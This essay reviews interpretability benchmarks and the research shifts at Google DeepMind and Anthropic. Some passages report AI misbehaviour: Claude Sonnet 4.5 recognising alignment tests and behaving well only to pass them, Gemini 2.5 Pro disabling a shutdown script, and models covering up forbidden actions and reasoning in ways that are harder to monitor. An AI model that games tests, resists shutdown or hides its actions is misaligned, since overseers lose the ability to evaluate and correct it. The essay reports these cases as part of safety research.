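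Moritz Hardt, who studies benchmarks, gives reasons to think that such concentration may do less harm than it appears to. Part of the evidence comes from Benjamin Recht and colleagues, who in 2019 built a new test set for ImageNet, the image collection behind deep learning's 2012 breakthrough, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Models were 11 to 14 percentage points less accurate on the new test set, but their ranking hardly changed. In 2024, Olawale Salaudeen and Hardt built ImageNot, a dataset similar in size to ImageNet but otherwise very different. When they retrained the main network designs of the ImageNet years on it, the designs ranked in the same order, so years of competition over ImageNet had picked out designs that were also better on a very different dataset.

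Rankings of interpretability methods have been unstable. The best method in MIB's shared task changed with the model, and SAEBench's metrics gave largely inconsistent rankings of similar SAEs. This makes it riskier for the field to concentrate on a few models and tasks, because a different choice could have produced a different winner.

Hardt's evidence also covers only the designs that people entered. Even a perfectly stable ranking can leave out a better approach that nobody developed because it would have scored badly at first.

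### Ideas that need time

Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position*, a position paper for ICML, that a field with one dominant way of judging work loses more of the ideas that could later find new uses. They call this loss an "exaptation tax". In biology, exaptation is when a trait that evolved for one function later serves another, as when bones in the jaws of early mammals' ancestors became part of the middle ear. Scientific ideas can find new uses in the same way, but only if someone keeps working on them in the meantime.

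Their examples come from machine learning. The mathematics behind backpropagation, the standard procedure for training neural networks, appeared in Seppo Linnainmaa's 1970 master's thesis on numerical errors, which didn't mention neural networks. U-Net, a design for outlining structures in medical images, later became the core of many image generators. The 2014 paper that introduced generative adversarial networks didn't claim to produce better images than existing methods. One reviewer thought it might not be strong enough for the conference, but the conference accepted it.

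Lotfi and colleagues would keep benchmarks. They accept David Donoho's argument that shared data, shared code and open competition speed up research because people can easily build on each other's work. But they quote Recht's description of machine learning as a search that "fixates on goals where hill climbing is possible". A new approach has to introduce an unfamiliar idea while matching the scores of methods that others have tuned for years. Neural machine translation, for instance, existed by 1997 but became competitive only after computing power, data and training methods improved.

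All of these examples survived, so they are poor evidence that benchmarks eliminate good ideas. At most, they show that recognition can take a long time. Lotfi and colleagues concede that nobody can observe an innovation that never happened, and compare the problem to conservation, where people protect many species without knowing which will matter. Some of their other evidence is less relevant to benchmarks. An analysis of 41 million papers found that AI tools narrow the topics scientists study, but it concerned the use of AI in science. Klinger and others did find that AI research had narrowed and that research involving companies was less diverse than academic research, but this points to corporate money and computing power at least as much as to leaderboards.

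Formal models of scientific communities, which Lotfi and colleagues attribute to Zollman, offer a more useful argument. In these models, well-connected communities agree sooner, but less connected ones are more likely to agree on the right answer because a misleading early result doesn't reach everyone at once. A public leaderboard connects a community very well, so if one of its metrics is faulty, as two of SAEBench's were, everyone who relies on it gets the same bad information.

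Lotfi and colleagues also think that interpretability is less suited to benchmarks than image recognition is. In their view, people have to work out together what counts as interpretable, whereas whether a photograph shows a bird does not depend on who evaluates the system. A benchmark may therefore lead a field to settle on one standard too soon. They overstate the difference between the two fields. Whether an attention head copies names is also a matter of fact, and the designers of a planted circuit know the right answer. But people do disagree about what they want from an explanation, which is why MIB has two circuit scores.

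As a remedy, Lotfi and colleagues propose that conferences run several scoring schemes in parallel, perhaps one for novelty and one for benchmark performance, and accept the best papers under each. They also suggest choosing at random among submissions of nearly equal quality. BlackboxNLP's special track for replications does something similar on a small scale by including work that would not win a leaderboard.

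### What interpretability benchmarks accept

The submission rules give more direct evidence for interpretability, because they determine which kinds of work can receive a score at all.

| Benchmark | Language models | What it scores | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIB | GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5, Gemma-2, Llama-3.1 | A circuit, or the features that hold a given concept | An account of what each part does, or evidence that the model lacks the concept |
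| SAEBench | Gemma-2-2B, Pythia-160M | A dictionary of latents | Explanations in any other form |
| AxBench | Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B | A way to detect a named concept or steer towards it | The discovery of a concept nobody has named |
| AuditBench | Llama 3.3 70B | A tool that helps an AI agent find a hidden behaviour | Tools that depend on a person's judgement |

The repetition is clearest in the choice of models and tasks. Three of the four benchmarks use Gemma-2-2B. The Mary-and-John task was the subject of a case study in 2022, and the findings were used to check automatic circuit finders in 2023. The task was then the basis of an InterpBench network in 2024 and one of MIB's tasks in 2025. Results on other models and behaviours are harder to compare, which gives researchers a reason to keep using the same ones.

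Methods are more varied, partly because the benchmarks have different requirements. Within a single benchmark, however, entrants tend to stay close to what already works. Three of the four teams in MIB's shared task built on the baselines, while the fourth, which scored whole paths, started from a substantially different idea. Recht's comment about hill climbing would lead us to expect this, but the teams also had only about eleven weeks between the call for entries and the deadline, and improving a working method was a sensible use of that time.

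AuditBench's rules are the most open because they score a result instead of a type of explanation. AuditBench compared prompting techniques with SAEs, steering and activation oracles. Such a test can even help an unfamiliar method. In May 2026, researchers at Anthropic introduced a method that would not fit MIB or SAEBench. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a language model to describe an activation in ordinary text and another copy to reconstruct the activation from the description. They train both copies with reinforcement learning that rewards accurate reconstruction.

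The training does not directly reward true or readable descriptions, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues needed other evidence that the text meant something. They compared the new tool with baselines on a shared automated benchmark in which an agent investigates a deliberately misaligned model, and agents with the tool did better. They also presented case studies from their pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, which showed what the tool could find that nobody had planted. In some of these, the descriptions indicated that the model believed it was being tested but did not say so, and the researchers checked such findings with independent methods.

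### Google DeepMind's change of direction

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 1 December 2025) explained the priorities of Google DeepMind's interpretability team. The team had given up the aim of fully reverse engineering networks and would instead work on problems it expected to matter for the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with human-level abilities across a wide range of tasks. If leaderboards were setting the field's direction, the largest laboratories might be expected to focus on scoring well on them.

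The team had already made SAEs a lower priority in March. By July, when Rob Wiblin interviewed the team's leader, Neel Nanda, Nanda no longer hoped for full reverse engineering. He thought a partial understanding of a model's concepts would still be useful alongside other safety techniques.

The December agenda attributes some of the slow progress to a bad measure. The team had spent much of 2024 trying to reduce the reconstruction error of SAEs at a given level of sparsity. New designs lowered this error, but nobody knew what a particular error implied about an SAE's usefulness. The team learned far more by trying SAEs on tasks that had a purpose beyond testing SAEs, and thinks it could not have confidently decided to move on without those tests.

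This is some of the best evidence that a common standard held interpretability back. The standard was reconstruction and sparsity, which researchers already relied on before SAEBench existed, rather than a leaderboard. A proxy metric can therefore narrow the range of methods without an official ranking, though a benchmark with other metrics can widen it again.

The agenda recommends that every project choose a proxy task, an objective test, run on today's models, that tracks progress towards the real goal. The team warns against optimising for it too hard. A lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now", could score perfectly on a test but miss a model that deceives people more carefully.

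Its leading example comes from Anthropic, where the rate of misaligned behaviour on existing alignment tests unexpectedly fell to 0% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model had become better at recognising tests and behaved well to pass them. When Jack Lindsey's team subtracted a direction associated with recognising tests from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. The goal was to make a safety test useful again, and SAEs did no better at this than simple steering.

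Measuring success on objective tasks is close to what Stephen Casper had called for in 2023, and the agenda acknowledges him, among others, for making similar points earlier. But each team chooses its own tasks, so two teams' results may be as hard to compare as two case studies were in 2022. The agenda also discourages open-ended exploration of tiny language models such as GPT-2 small, and of models with planted behaviours, because their quirks may not carry over to frontier models. It allows such projects if they have a convincing goal and test, and it supports auditing games. Still, it discourages people from looking for new ideas in MIB's most familiar task in GPT-2 small.

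The effect on the variety of methods is mixed. According to the agenda, researchers should begin with the simplest techniques, including ones that don't look inside the model. In one investigation, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of mathematics problems. The team read the model's written reasoning and suspected that it was confused about which instruction came first. After they added a sentence giving shutdown absolute priority, the model always complied. That explanation would not have qualified for any interpretability benchmark for circuits or SAEs, because it needed no access to activations. But the team also wants researchers to develop new methods only after standard ones fall short on a worthwhile task, which could discourage methods that take years to mature.

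One commenter on the agenda made this objection forcefully, arguing that people cannot usually say in advance how a major discovery will be useful. Newton and Darwin, the commenter said, would have struggled to describe the impact of theories they had not yet invented. The commenter also thought deep learning had already put the study of cognition on hold in favour of measures that are easier to read, which is close to Koch and Peterson's view. The team had already addressed this kind of criticism. It agreed that part of the field should pursue basic science, though its members disagreed about how large that part should be. But it thought researchers already did too much curiosity-driven work because they enjoy it, and suggested checking after about two weeks whether an exploratory project showed promise.

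### Anthropic's change of direction

Anthropic's team announced a similar change later and arrived at it by a different route. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, at the end of 2025 Lindsey's group usually started with a puzzling behaviour and followed its curiosity, using features, probes, steering and whatever else seemed promising. The group found objective tasks useful for checking a result at the end but not for guiding the work, and was wary of focusing on them too much. The DeepMind team nevertheless considered the group unusually successful at exploratory research.

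A year later, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team had historically aimed to fully understand the mechanisms of neural networks by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. The team now gives more weight to research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and to studying models at several levels of abstraction.

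The first reasons on Lindsey's list concern changes in the models. People have mostly watched for bad behaviour by reading what models write, including their step-by-step reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve more problems without writing out its reasoning than earlier Claude models could, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Anthropic therefore wants monitors that read activations directly. Models had also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators needed to know why. Such incidents would have created a demand for quick answers even without shared benchmarks.

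Both laboratories moved away from complete reverse engineering within about a year. That could narrow the field more than MIB did, since the two laboratories employ many of its best-known researchers and release many of its tools. Both teams still use several kinds of tool, however, and have not settled on a single method. They share a preference for problems with an early practical use.

### Fashion, funding and shared tools

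The concentration on SAEs, the clearest case of narrowing in interpretability, began before the common tests. Researchers had turned to SAEs because of superposition, the theory that a network with more concepts than neurons stores unrelated concepts in the same neurons. If the theory is right, a neuron may respond to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars, and researchers must separate such concepts with a method like an SAE before they can study the network.

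Nick Cammarata, who helped find the early evidence for this theory, now thinks the field misread that evidence. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* describes how a few famous examples led researchers to stop studying neurons directly and work on increasingly elaborate decompositions. One example, from Olah and colleagues' *Zoom In*, was a circuit in which a car detector seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons. The article showed no other circuit of this kind, and Cammarata knows of none with the right structure.

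Cammarata retrained InceptionV1, the image classifier from the early circuits work, with ordinary improvements to its design but the same size and training data. The share of last-layer neurons that were easy to interpret rose from almost zero to 99–100%. Preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, a much larger language model, suggest that roughly 90% of its neurons' positive and negative responses each have one main function and only 2–4% remain unexplained. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and admits that the percentages depend on the chosen thresholds, especially for weak activations.

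The claims are recent and need outside tests. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) welcomed them and a related result from Goodfire, the company where Cammarata works. In that experiment, removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations increased a model's prediction error by only 2.9%. But testingthewaters pointed out that nobody outside the leading laboratories knows whether the techniques work on models whose designs are secret.

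Even if Cammarata is only partly right, fashion explains the episode better than leaderboards do. An influential theory made one method look necessary, and researchers put effort into it before anyone had compared it thoroughly with the alternatives. The benchmarks of 2025 then worked against the fashion, because simpler methods often matched or beat SAEs. Researchers who doubted SAEs could point to these results instead of arguing about whether a feature looked meaningful.

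Money could influence research in a similar way to fashion. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. Such interest can draw people towards a line of research before any common test has confirmed it. But the talks came after the SAE boom and concerned work that challenges SAEs, so they can't explain why research had concentrated on SAEs earlier. They suggest that funding may be as likely to promote a new approach as to entrench an old one.

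Shared tools probably have a more lasting effect. Lotfi and colleagues describe how early advantages accumulate as more people adopt a tool and build on it. Gemma-2-2B fits this description well. Research first concentrated on it because free, ready-made SAEs and transcoders were available, and its use in benchmarks gave researchers another reason to choose it. The two causes are hard to separate because the same groups often produced both the tools and the benchmarks.

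A few laboratories also influenced one another directly. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk given the day after the DeepMind agenda appeared, Nanda began with Anthropic's work on Sonnet 4.5 as one of the case studies that had shaped the new approach. One successful example from a respected team had helped to redirect another large team, though neither had submitted anything to a common leaderboard. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) already listed pragmatic interpretability as a research agenda, with steering and probing as typical tools. Another commenter on the DeepMind post, a long-standing critic of mechanistic interpretability, complained that the older approach had dominated for years because the community deferred too much to its leading figures.
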